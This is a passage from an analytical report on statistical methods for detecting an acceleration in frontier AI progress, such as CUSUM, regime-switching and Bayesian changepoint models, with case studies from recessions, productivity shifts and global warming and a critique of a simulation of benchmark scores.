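Each ordinary release between the start of monitoring and the onset of the acceleration adds about nine-tenths of a release to the detection delay, because the sum stays near zero while the boundary keeps moving away from it. Kirch and Weber (2018), in *Modified sequential change point procedures based on estimating functions*, attribute the same effect to dilution. The rule compares the training data with all later observations, so when the change comes late, those observations include many from before it.

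Discarding old observations helps a monitoring rule detect a change that comes well after monitoring starts. Kirch and Weber simulated 100 training observations followed by 200 monitored ones, with the change halfway through the monitoring. The standard rule detected it 45% of the time. Adding a reset like Page's raised this to 55%, and dropping the oldest 40% of the monitored data raised it to 74%. They also tried the rules on monthly youth homicides in Boston, which fell around the start of a policing programme in 1996. All the rules they compared detected the fall when the training data ended just before it, but only the rule that drops the oldest 40% did when the training data ended one or two years earlier.

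A small acceleration might never reach the boundary. With twelve training rises, the boundary eventually widens by 0.47 standard deviations per release, while a 25% rise in growth adds 0.25 to the sum. The analyst would need at least 44 training rises, or more than seven years of steady progress, to expect the sum to cross the boundary.

Updating the old average as releases come in can absorb the start of an acceleration into the baseline. Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2010) found that monitoring several measures at once can improve detection when the series change together. The ECI and METR's time horizon should both respond to an acceleration, but they score many of the same models, so a lucky training run would raise both.

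### Tests for explosive growth

A feedback loop in AI research might make the growth rate keep rising instead of settling at a new constant rate. Economists call this explosive growth and look for it in asset prices, where it can indicate a bubble.

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, fit a regression of each change in price on the previous price level:

change = α + β × previous level + noise.

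β is zero if prices follow a random walk and positive if they rise faster the higher they get. The full regression also includes recent price changes. The test divides the estimate of β by its standard error. To check the latest observation, it repeats this for every stretch of data that ends there and exceeds a minimum length, then keeps the largest result.

Varying the test's start date matters when the record contains an earlier episode. Phillips and colleagues applied the test to US share prices from 1871 to 2010 and found all the well-known booms and crashes. An older version that always starts from the first observation found only two episodes. They also report that if a second bubble lasts longer than the first, the older version detects the second with a delay equal to the length of the first.

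An episode counts as a bubble only if it lasts at least δ log(T) observations, where T is the length of the record and δ depends on how often the data arrive. For a minimum of about a year in 30 years of monthly data, Phillips and colleagues suggest a δ of 5. In *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), a study of European carbon permits, the rule gives a minimum of seven weeks. For thirteen record-setting models, log(T) is 2.6, so with δ at 1 an episode would have to last three releases, or about six months.

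An episode must last at least six months to count, but detecting one could take much longer because the regression needs enough data to estimate β. The shortest stretch in the share-price study was 36 months, and waiting for the same number of record-setting models would take six years.

A positive β would also be hard to interpret. According to the study of carbon permits, false positives are a serious risk when errors are correlated. The AI record is too short to rule out such correlation. A one-time doubling of the slope can also make β positive, because both the scores and the rises are higher after the break. A positive result would therefore be evidence of faster progress, but not of a feedback loop.

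### Hamilton's filter

Like Shiryaev's rule, a regime-switching model gives a running probability that growth has changed. The economist James Hamilton introduced the best-known version in 1989, modeling US output as moving between hidden states of faster and slower growth. Economists now use such models to identify recessions.

For AI, suppose progress is either slow, with an average rise of 2.5 points, or fast, with an average of 5. Let p be the current probability of the fast state. After each release, the filter updates p in the same two steps as Shiryaev's rule. The first step, which predicts the state before looking at the new score, now also allows for a return to slow growth:

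q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

where a is the chance of moving from slow to fast and b the chance of moving back. The second step reweights q by the likelihood ratio L of the new score, exactly as before.

If p = 2%, a = 1% and b = 2%, the prediction step raises the probability to 2.9%. If the next model beats the record by 6.5 points, L is 3.0 and the probability rises to 8%. The table continues this calculation for the invented data from the CUSUM example, in which growth doubles just before release 5 and the CUSUM signals at release 9.

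| Release | Rise in points | Probability, starting from 2% | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 8% | 44% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 8% | 41% |
| 7 | 5.0 | 14% | 53% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 19% | 60% |
| 9 | 6.0 | 37% | 78% |

By release 9, one analyst thinks an acceleration is likely and the other still doubts it.

Each release multiplies the odds of the fast state by L, and the logarithm of L averages 0.5 after growth doubles. The typical number of releases needed is therefore roughly the required rise in log odds divided by 0.5. Moving from a probability of 2% to 80% requires a rise of 5.3, which takes about 10 or 11 releases, or 21 months. If the probability starts at 20%, the required rise is 2.8, which takes 5 or 6 releases, or 11 months.

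Both delays are approximate. Overshooting 80% adds slightly more than one release on average. With the values of a and b above, the prediction step shortens the first delay by about one release and hardly changes the second.

### Online change-point detection

Hamilton's filter needs a fixed list of states, but the method in Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) allows each new period to have its own growth rate. It estimates how long the current period has lasted, called the run length. At each observation the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, which means that a new period has begun. In the simplest version, the chance of a drop is always 1/λ, where λ is the average length of a period.

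Bayesian online changepoint detection keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change. For each run length, it forecasts the next observation from the data since that change, then raises the probability of the run lengths that forecast well. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the calculation as essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, the family that includes Hamilton's model. Unlike Hamilton's model, this method gives the average for a new period a prior distribution over many possible values, so it can detect a growth rate that has never occurred before.

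This flexibility makes detection slower. Suppose the prior for the new average rise is a normal distribution centred on the old 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If rises then average exactly 5 points, the same kind of rough calculation suggests that the probability of a change takes about 14 releases to go from 2% to 80%, compared with ten or eleven when the new rate is known. Starting from 20%, it takes about nine. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 10 points raises these figures to about 16 and 11. The prior gives weight to many wrong growth rates, so each score adds less evidence for a change.

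Adams and MacKay chose the priors by hand in their examples. They set λ, the expected time between breaks, to 250 trading days (about a year) for daily share returns and to 1,000 weeks for fatal coal-mining explosions from 1851 to 1962. Both records had hundreds of observations or more. The frontier trend has far fewer, so the choice of prior affects the delay in detecting a break much more.

### A growth rate never seen before

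Analysts usually use past data to estimate the average growth rate in each state of a switching model and the chances of moving between states. If AI has never sped up research enough to double the rate of progress, the past data contain no examples of the fast state. Its average growth rate is then unknown, and the estimated chance of entering it is zero, so if its probability starts at zero, it stays there whatever the new scores are.

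A regime-switching model will fit the new scores into the states it already has. If it has only a normal state and a slow one, it will treat a doubling of the growth rate as a run of good results in the normal state and never report an acceleration. If it has a fast state but actual growth is even faster, it will detect the change but underestimate it. For example, if growth quadrupled and the model's fast state were a doubling, the probability it assigns to that state would rise from 2% to 80% in about two releases, but it would then forecast only half the true growth.

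A switching model can also have difficulty distinguishing a very noisy period from one of explosive growth when the noise differs between states, as Phillips and colleagues note. A new family of AI models with unusually scattered scores might cause the same problem.

An analyst can add the missing state by judgement, choosing its average growth rate from models of AI-driven research and its chance of arrival from an opinion about how close AI-driven research is. This is reasonable, but the delay then depends on both choices. The table shows roughly how many releases it takes to reach 80% if growth actually doubles to 5 points per release.

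| Average rise assumed for the fast state | From 2% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 points | 14 | 7 |
| 5 points | 11 | 6 |
| 6.25 points | 14 | 7 |
| 7.5 points | No progress on average | No progress on average |

In the last row, the analyst expects growth to triple but it only doubles, so new scores fall on average halfway between the predictions of the two states and favour neither. If the analyst expects growth to more than triple, a real doubling counts as evidence against the fast state. Detecting moderate accelerations therefore requires several fast states or a broad prior on the new growth rate.

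The starting probability matters even more. With the right average, someone who begins at 50% reaches 80% after about three releases, while someone who begins at 0.1% needs about 17, or nearly three years.

Past data can do little to settle this disagreement. If no acceleration began during twelve releases, the record would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of up to about 22% that one begins at any given release. The speed-up of April 2024 is one example of a change, but its loose link to reasoning models makes it weak evidence about how often AI speeds up its own development. Empirical Bayes methods, such as the rule in Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, handle a prior that is only partly known, but estimating the prior from data takes more past changes than AI has had.

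Analysts could publish the likelihood ratio alongside their probability, so that readers can start from their own prior. In the invented record, releases 5 to 9 together multiply the odds of a doubling by about 15. If we ignore the small effect of the prediction step, a reader with a prior of 2% would end at 23%, and one with a prior of 20% would end at 79%. The ratio depends on the growth rate assumed for the fast state, so a careful analyst would publish it for several rates.

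## How late past changes were recognised in economics and climate science

Economists have run these methods on live data for decades and have often left a public record of what they concluded and when. Recessions are the best-documented cases because the United States dates them officially. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides the month when each expansion peaked and the month when each recession reached its trough.

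### Recessions

The delays below run from each turning point to its announcement, using the dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*.

| Recession | Delay in announcing the peak | Recession still to come at that point | Delay in announcing the trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 1980 | 5 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| July 1981 to November 1982 | 6 months | 10 months | 8 months |
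| July 1990 to March 1991 | 9 months | None | 21 months |
| March to November 2001 | 8 months | None (final month) | 20 months |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | 12 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| February to April 2020 | 4 months | None | 15 months |

The committee took about seven months on average to announce a peak and fifteen to announce a trough. Troughs are the closer parallel to an acceleration in AI, because growth picks up after them. Only two of the six recessions continued for more than a month after the committee announced the peak.

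Part of this delay is deliberate, because the committee rarely changes a date it has announced. An analyst can set a statistical model to identify a turning point sooner. *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton, 2010) compared how well several such models had performed with the figures available at the time.

The simplest, which he built with Marcelle Chauvet, uses only quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Output shrank at an average annual rate of 1.2% in quarters that NBER counts as recession and grew at 4.5% in other quarters. The standard deviation around each average is about 3.4 points, so the averages are 1.7 standard deviations apart, compared with one in the standard AI example. One quarter's GDP figure therefore provides nearly three times as much information as a record-setting model does in that example.

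Even so, the model didn't call the recession that began in December 2007 until January 2009, thirteen months after the peak and one month after the committee. GDP figures published at the time showed slight declines in the last quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008, and growth of 0.9% and 2.8% in the two quarters between. On the averages above, growth of 2.8% cuts the odds of a recession by more than 40%. The model's recession probability was still 46.9% in October 2008. Output then fell at a rate of 3.9% in the fourth quarter, which by itself multiplies the odds by about 15, and the probability rose to 88.4%. Hamilton thinks the model made the correct call, given that it used only GDP. An AI acceleration that started as mildly as this recession would be just as hard to tell from noise.

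A model by Chauvet and Jeremy Piger estimates the probability of recession from four monthly indicators: industrial production, personal income, sales and employment. Their 2008 rule signals a recession once this probability has exceeded 80% for three consecutive months. The estimate for September 2008 was 99.2%, but the first estimate for October was 16.1%, because production and income had started growing again. The recalculated probabilities for July to September all stayed above 80%, so the rule would still have signalled the recession on 1 January 2009, again thirteen months after it began. It would have signalled the recovery sooner, in January 2010, seven months after the trough and eight months before the committee announced it.

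Other models were much quicker. In April 2008 Hamilton publicised one, based on employment in 48 states, that showed a national recession was virtually certain. Chauvet announced a recession the same month using payroll figures. A model of the unemployment rate gave a 95% probability of recession by early September. But Hamilton wouldn't rely on the state model in the next recession, because it treats data from different states as almost independent evidence, and he has doubts about the unemployment model too. When many models are in use, at least one will usually turn out to have been early.

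Models that fit the past well have also failed badly when used to forecast in real time. In 1988 James Stock and Mark Watson began publishing monthly recession probabilities from a model that relied partly on the gap between the interest rates on company debt and government bills. This gap had widened sharply before every recession in their data. It barely widened before the 1990 recession, and the model kept forecasting no recession. Their index of current conditions did signal a recession by November 1990, about four months after the economy peaked. On 20 August 2008, a different model, based on interest rates, put the chance of a recession within a year at 10%, when the economy had already been in one for eight months.

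Because economic data are later revised, recognising a recession as it happens is harder than tests on revised data suggest. By the end of 2002, official figures showed that output had fallen for three consecutive quarters in 2001. The figures published in January 2002, when the recession was already over, gave a much less clear signal. When Chauvet and Hamilton reran their GDP model using only the data available at each date, it was so much less reliable that they recommended waiting an extra quarter before drawing any conclusion.

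### The collapse of 2020

On 26 March 2020 the US Labor Department reported that 3.28 million people had filed new claims for unemployment benefits in one week, up from 282,000 the week before. The previous record, set in 1982, was 695,000. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) dated the peak in economic activity to February, more than ten weeks after the Labor Department's report. NBER now puts the recession's length at two months, so it was already over when the committee made its announcement.

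Weekly data helped, but the size of the change mattered more. Claims rose so far outside their usual range that a single observation was enough, and even the crude Shewhart chart would have detected the change. The cause was also obvious, because governments had just closed large parts of the economy. Long delays are a problem when a change is about as large as the noise. If AI progress suddenly became ten times faster, one or two releases would probably be enough to show it.

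### The productivity slowdown and the revival

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) estimates that US business productivity, measured as output per hour, grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and about 3% again from 1996. Yearly growth rates also vary by about as much as these shifts, according to *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004).

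These are the same proportions as in the standard AI example, where the CUSUM needed about five observations. At one observation a year, that takes about five years. Quarterly figures would hardly speed this up, because they are much noisier.

Economists took about five years to recognise the slowdown in growth after 1973. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970. It cut its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues report that academic economists began to agree on a slowdown only in the late 1970s. The delay may have done harm, since many economists believe that policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow, set interest rates too low and so contributed to double-digit inflation.

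Forecasters were also slow to recognise the mid-1990s acceleration. The table gives three estimates of long-run productivity growth, made in January or February of each year, with the official growth figure for 1996 as it stood at the time.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
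| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 1996, as then published | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

In early 1997, the data suggested that productivity growth had slowed. Two years later, statisticians had raised the growth figure for 1996 by 1.8 percentage points, more than the shift economists were trying to detect. The original figures didn't yet show the acceleration, so no test of them could have found it.

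Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely reproduces these forecasts. Each year, the forecaster moves the old estimate 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate).

After a lasting change in growth, this rule's estimate takes almost six years to move halfway to the new rate. A forecaster who adjusted faster would also react more to every unusual year. When Edge and colleagues tried a higher weight, 0.219, the estimates fluctuated more than the published forecasts.

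Part of the jump in the forecasts in early 2000 came from a change in how statisticians measured output, made in late 1999. The professional forecasters attributed about 0.2 points of their higher estimates to this revision. The new method raised measured growth more for the years before 1995 than for the years after. An analyst who compared new figures with an old estimate of the trend would have overstated the acceleration.

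Formal break tests did no better on the broadest data. Edge and colleagues tested figures from 1948 to 2003 for a single break in productivity growth outside farming and found a p-value of about 10%, thirty years after the slowdown and eight years after the acceleration. The two changes went in opposite directions, which makes a test for a single break less likely to find either. When Edge and colleagues included farming, the p-value fell to about 1%, so the result depended on which of two similar series they used. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, looked at the manufacturing of durable goods, which includes computers, and found strong evidence of a break in the mid-1990s.

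### Finding the trend sooner

Adding other kinds of data helped more than improving the test. In theory, wages and consumer spending per hour worked should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, but their short-run fluctuations partly differ. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, fitted a switching model to all three series and found that productivity figures alone were not enough to establish a change of regime.

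In their 2006 article, they reran the model on the data available each August. It would have given a first sign of the acceleration within a year and a conclusive one within two, by 1999. The 2003 version had put the delay at one quarter. The two-year estimate counts from 1997, the model's start date for the acceleration. If the acceleration began in 1995, as many economists think, the conclusive signal would have taken four years.

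The same model may also have given a correct warning and then reversed it. In mid-2005 it started to indicate a return to slow growth, because wages were rising slowly. After statisticians revised wage growth upwards, the model's estimated probability of slow growth fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. Yet economists now commonly date the end of the productivity revival to around 2005. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, states that long-run productivity growth must change often, be hard to identify in real time, or both.

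Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, spotted the acceleration of the 1990s earlier because he distrusted the official productivity figures. According to Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, he thought they did not fit the surge in spending on information technology. He looked at detailed industry data and talked to executives. Shops were using software to hold less stock, trucking companies were using GPS to avoid empty return trips, and manufacturers were using computer-aided design to reduce waste. In September 1996 he argued that productivity was rising faster than the data showed, so the economy could grow quickly without causing inflation. His view helped persuade the Fed to hold interest rates steady that year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

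Greenspan was about three years ahead of most forecasters. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) describes the order in which the Fed's policymakers changed their minds: anecdotes came first, then distrust of the data and forecasts, and eventually revisions. But this is a single case, which people remember because it turned out well. There would probably have been similar anecdotes even if computers had helped only a few industries. Greenspan's evidence was enough to justify leaving interest rates alone, a decision the Fed could reverse at its next meeting, but it didn't confirm a change in the trend.

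Other economists attributed the gains to the business cycle. Many changed their minds only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing fairly strongly. More data from the preceding boom would have been less decisive, because productivity would have grown quickly then under either explanation.

### Has AI raised productivity growth yet?

US productivity growth has picked up again, and economists are once more unsure whether it will last. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes the benefits of AI are starting to appear, but says confirming a long-term trend will take several more periods of sustained growth.

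The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a switching model to data up to the end of 2025. The model puts the probability of a high-growth regime at 57% based on output per hour, but at 21% based on total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment and other resources that workers use. Companies have invested heavily in AI, so part of the rise in output per hour may come from workers having more equipment.

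The San Francisco Fed also ran the model on data ending in 1997, about two years into the last acceleration. Both probabilities were rising but neither was conclusive, and output per hour again gave the stronger signal. The test used revised data, so the uncertainty in 1997 was greater than these results suggest. The similarity is mildly encouraging for optimists, but a temporary upturn could look much the same at this stage.

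The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate of 2.5% for trend growth outside farming, the highest since the revival of 1997–2005. But a higher trend estimate does not show that AI is responsible. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small group of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022. Growth has been faster in industries that use AI more, but this explains little of the overall shift.

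If growth has permanently doubled, the earlier estimate of five years suggests that the data might confirm it around 2028 if the change began in 2023, or around 2030 if it began in 2025.

### Global warming

Climate scientists face a similar problem in detecting changes in the rate of warming. Global temperatures have risen by roughly 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s, but individual years scatter around this trend by about 0.1 °C, or five years' worth of warming. Much of the scatter comes from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so.

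The record heat of 2023 prompted claims that warming had sped up. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested this in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), using methods that search for changes in the warming rate at unknown dates and allow for correlation between neighbouring years. In most temperature records they found no change after the 1970s. They also calculated that the rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for their methods to detect it, and by more if the change was very recent. Warming could therefore have accelerated substantially without the data yet being able to confirm it.

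Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf found that warming had sped up in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, first posted in 2025. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions (which cool the planet for a year or two) and changes in the sun's output had affected each temperature, and subtracted those effects. Scientists measure all three separately from global temperature. In the adjusted data, the planet has warmed by roughly 0.35 °C per decade since about 2015, significantly faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

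The formula for scores that scatter around a fixed line gives a rough estimate of how much this kind of adjustment helps. If the warming rate rises from 0.2 to 0.35 °C per decade and the yearly scatter is 0.1 °C, a rule with about one false alarm in 60 years takes roughly ten years to detect the change. Halving the scatter reduces this to about six and a half years.

Comparing the two papers is an imperfect measure of this benefit, because Foster and Rahmstorf used different statistical tests and had data for 2024, which Beaulieu and colleagues did not. But El Niño had added to the heat of 2023 and 2024, so removing its effect lowered the temperatures that had prompted the claims. The acceleration remained because the rest of the record had become much less noisy.

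Removing known noise can prevent false alarms. After the very strong El Niño of 1998, warming seemed to slow for more than a decade. In 2011 Foster and Rahmstorf adjusted temperatures from 1979 to 2010 for El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation, and found steady warming throughout.

Cleaner shipping fuel is one possible cause of the recent acceleration in warming, because sulphur pollution from ships reflects sunlight and new rules cut it sharply in 2020. But we can't separate its effect from those of other causes using the change in slope alone.

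The table compares the main delays. Onset dates for productivity and warming are approximate.

| Change | Onset | Recognition | Method | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recession | March 2001 | November 2001 | NBER committee | 8 months |
| US recession | December 2007 | December 2008 | NBER committee | 12 months |
| US recession | December 2007 | January 2009 | Chauvet and Piger's switching model | 13 months |
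| US recession | February 2020 | March 2020 | Weekly unemployment claims | 1 month |
| US recession | February 2020 | June 2020 | NBER committee | 4 months |
| Productivity slowdown | 1973 | 1977–79 | Official forecasts | 4–6 years |
| Productivity acceleration | 1995 | September 1996 | Greenspan's reading of industry evidence | 1–2 years |
| Productivity acceleration | 1995 | 1999 | Kahn and Rich's switching model, run later on the data of the time | 4 years |
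| Productivity acceleration | 1995 | 2000 | Published forecasts | 5 years |
| Faster warming | 2015 | Not yet, on data to 2023 | Search for changes of slope | More than 8 years |
| Faster warming | 2015 | 2025 | Trend tests after removing known noise | 10 years |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Data on AI progress arrive faster than productivity statistics. Five observations take five years to collect with annual figures, but about nine months at the recent pace of record-setting models. But economists had a much longer history to learn from. Chauvet and Hamilton fitted their model to more than 200 quarters, including 45 in recession. The ECI has thirteen record-setting models since September 2024 and no known example of the fast state.

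AI scores also change after publication, though Epoch AI's refits have so far changed them less than revisions changed the productivity figures. METR's new set of tasks is more like the accounting change of 1999.

The approach that worked for warming would be harder to apply to AI. El Niño has its own index, based on conditions in the Pacific, but nobody publishes a separate measure of how lucky a training run was. Analysts could adjust for the computing power behind each model, where companies disclose it, and this would help identify the causes of progress. But a rise in computing power can itself speed up progress, so subtracting its effect could hide a real acceleration in the frontier trend.

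Kahn and Rich's use of several series is a more promising approach, provided that the series have different sources of error. METR's time horizon and the ECI share some sources of error.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI research is that each improvement in AI could shorten the time to the next. Recessions and warming also involve feedback, since layoffs reduce spending and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more heat, but it doesn't work in the same way. When forecasters accepted in 2000 that productivity growth had accelerated, it was still close to 3% a year, and it stayed near that rate for about five more years. If AI improvements did speed up later ones, the rate of progress could already have changed by the time analysts confirmed it.

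## Simulated acceleration in AI benchmark data

There is no confirmed case of AI-driven acceleration on which to test detection methods, whereas economists can test theirs on past recessions. Ho and colleagues therefore generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress suddenly speeds up, then measured how long a simple rule took to detect the change. The rule detected a doubling in the pace of progress in two to three months, compared with about ten in the standard example. But it raises many false alarms, and the artificial data are much cleaner than real benchmark data.

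### How the simulation works

The simulated trend in model capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then climbs two, four or eight times as fast. The initial slope, about 0.55 units a year, comes from real models. One unit equals about 24 ECI points, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

In the paper's example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years. Each model's capability differs from the trend by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. That is about 1.2 ECI points, or a month of progress.

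The simulation also includes 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the models' original rate even after the models' progress accelerates. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and its score on each depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues keep only scores between 5% and 95%.

The detection step uses only these scores. It estimates the models' capabilities from them, as Epoch AI does with real results, and fits a line with one bend to those of the frontier models, placing the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It flags an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeds a threshold.

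AI companies define some of their safety thresholds in similar terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a threshold that is met when progress is at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. It argues that benchmarks are currently the only workable way to measure speed objectively, and that they can track the rate of change even if they miss some important abilities.

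However, a ratio of slopes is a poor test statistic because it doesn't account for how precisely the data determine each slope. A ratio of 2.1 estimated from three new models counts as much as one estimated from thirty. The CUSUM avoids this problem because it signals acceleration only after enough evidence has built up.

Whether an acceleration is detected also depends on the threshold. Ho and colleagues don't state the one they used in the simulations, but on real scores they used a ratio of 2, and the speed-up of April 2024 fell just short of it. If they also used 2 to look for a simulated doubling, more data wouldn't make detection certain, because the estimated ratio would settle close to 2 and could end up on either side. A lower threshold would solve this but cause more false alarms.

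### What affected the delay

The rule detected a doubling in two to three months when noise was at its baseline level and all models accelerated. The noise level had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half to four times the baseline multiplied the delay by 4.1 on average.

This is almost exactly what theory predicts for scores that scatter independently around a fixed line, where the delay grows as the two-thirds power of the noise, so eight times the noise means four times the delay. If the noise accumulated from model to model, the delay would grow as the square of the noise, so eight times the noise would mean about 64 times the delay.

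Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The difference is small because the models that accelerate soon pull ahead and set most of the records. This is encouraging for real monitoring, since an acceleration may begin at one or two companies.

The size of the acceleration hardly affected how long the rule took to detect it, which surprised Ho and colleagues. The rule detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling. In theory, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, and an eightfold acceleration about a quarter as long. False alarms may partly explain the small difference, because a rule that often signals when nothing has happened will also signal early in many runs with an acceleration, whatever its size.

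Some details of the experiment are unclear because the main text and the appendix differ. In the narrow scenario, a quarter of models accelerate according to the main text, but a tenth according to the appendix. The appendix also lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times instead of 2, 4 and 8. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues also applied the rule to simulated records without any acceleration. It produced false alarms in 38% of them on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

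Suppose the rule never misses a real acceleration, and an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated. Of 1,000 such cases, progress has accelerated in 100, and all of them trigger an alarm. The rule also raises a false alarm in 38% of the other 900 cases, or 342. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 100/442, or about 23%.

The table repeats this calculation for other starting probabilities and false positive rates, still assuming perfect detection.

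| Probability before the alarm | After it, at 14% false positives | At 38% | At 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 38% | 19% | 14% |
| 10% | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% | 32% |

The 8% and 20% come from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions.

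These are only rough guides to the right starting probability. A doubling is more likely than the tripling in the survey, but an acceleration is less likely to occur in the few months an analyst is checking than at some point before 2029.

At a false positive rate of 38%, an alarm multiplies the odds of an acceleration by at most 2.6. For an alarm to raise the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 80%, the false positive rate would have to be below 3%. Repeating the test a month later would add little evidence, because most of the data would be the same.

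The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If the rule detects 90% of real accelerations, a record without an alarm lowers the probability of acceleration from 10% to about 2%.

In a summary for general readers, Ho and colleagues write that they can "reliably" detect a doubling within two to three months, but they leave out the false positive rate. The paper is more careful and recommends using the rule, together with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

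### Why theory gives longer delays

A delay of two to three months is consistent with the ten months that the CUSUM took in the standard example, because the two calculations allow different numbers of false alarms and use very different data.

The CUSUM in the standard example gives one false alarm every ten years on average, or about a 10% chance of one in any given year. Ho and colleagues' 38% false-alarm rate applies to an observation window whose length varied. If we treat it as an annual rate and set the CUSUM to the same rate, its detection delay falls from about ten months to between five and six.

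The rest of the gap comes from the data. The table starts from the simulation's example settings and changes one assumption at a time until it reaches the standard example. Each row gives the approximate delay before the best possible test detects a doubling, with one false alarm in ten years.

| Data | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| 60 models a year, scattering by 1.2 points around a fixed line | 2 |
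| Six record-setting models a year instead | 4 |
| Scatter of 2.5 points as well | 6 |
| Noise that also accumulates from model to model | 16 |

The last figure is the first-order one, which Siegmund's approximation lowers to ten months.

The number of useful models greatly affects how long it takes to confirm an acceleration. All the simulated models lie close to the trend, so even those that set no record are very useful for estimating it. Real models vary far more. Those released in April 2026 alone have ECI scores from 142 to 162 in Epoch AI's data, a range equal to more than a year's progress, and most of them provide little information about the frontier.

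Even the simulated frontier advances unusually often. With the example settings, about a quarter of the models would set a record, or roughly 15 a year, rising to about 25 after a doubling. That would be about six new records in three months, compared with one or two in the real data.

The first row also suggests that, on the simulated data, an ideal test would need about two months to detect an acceleration while giving one false alarm in ten years. Ho and colleagues' rule takes about as long but gives far more false alarms. On data as clean as theirs, the sequential methods they recommend would reduce false alarms more than they would shorten the delay.

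### What the simulation leaves out

Simulated models get scores as soon as they exist, but Epoch AI's own benchmark runs don't include real models that are only deployed internally. Progress at five times the current trend would add about 14 extra ECI points in three months, far more than the noise, but outsiders wouldn't see any of that gain until a model was released.

Real releases are also less regular than simulated ones. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A rule that relies on new records would have had no new data during that time. The pace of releases can also change, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One reason is that the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

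The simulation also omits one-off jumps in level. The fitted line has a bend but no step, so a jump appears as a steeper slope. Suppose one model in the standard example gains 6 points more than usual, after which progress continues at the old rate. Without any other noise, the estimated ratio of slopes is still above 2 after the second release, enough to trigger an alarm at that threshold. It falls to about 1.5 by the fourth. Real changes can combine a jump with a steeper trend, as Epoch AI found for the arrival of reasoning models.

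Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real acceleration might also build up gradually. A feedback loop could begin with a small increase in the speed of progress, which a rule designed to detect a sudden doubling would miss at first.

The simulated benchmarks are also unrealistically convenient. Ho and colleagues describe a set-up in which a model can take any of the 30 benchmarks, including harder ones from later in the simulated decade. In reality, developers have to write harder tests after the old ones have started to become too easy. If models suddenly improve faster, many of their scores may approach 100% before new tests are ready, which would make it hard to tell the best models apart.

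Under the ECI formula, a score of exactly 100% would imply infinite capability, so analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of number affects the resulting ECI scores.

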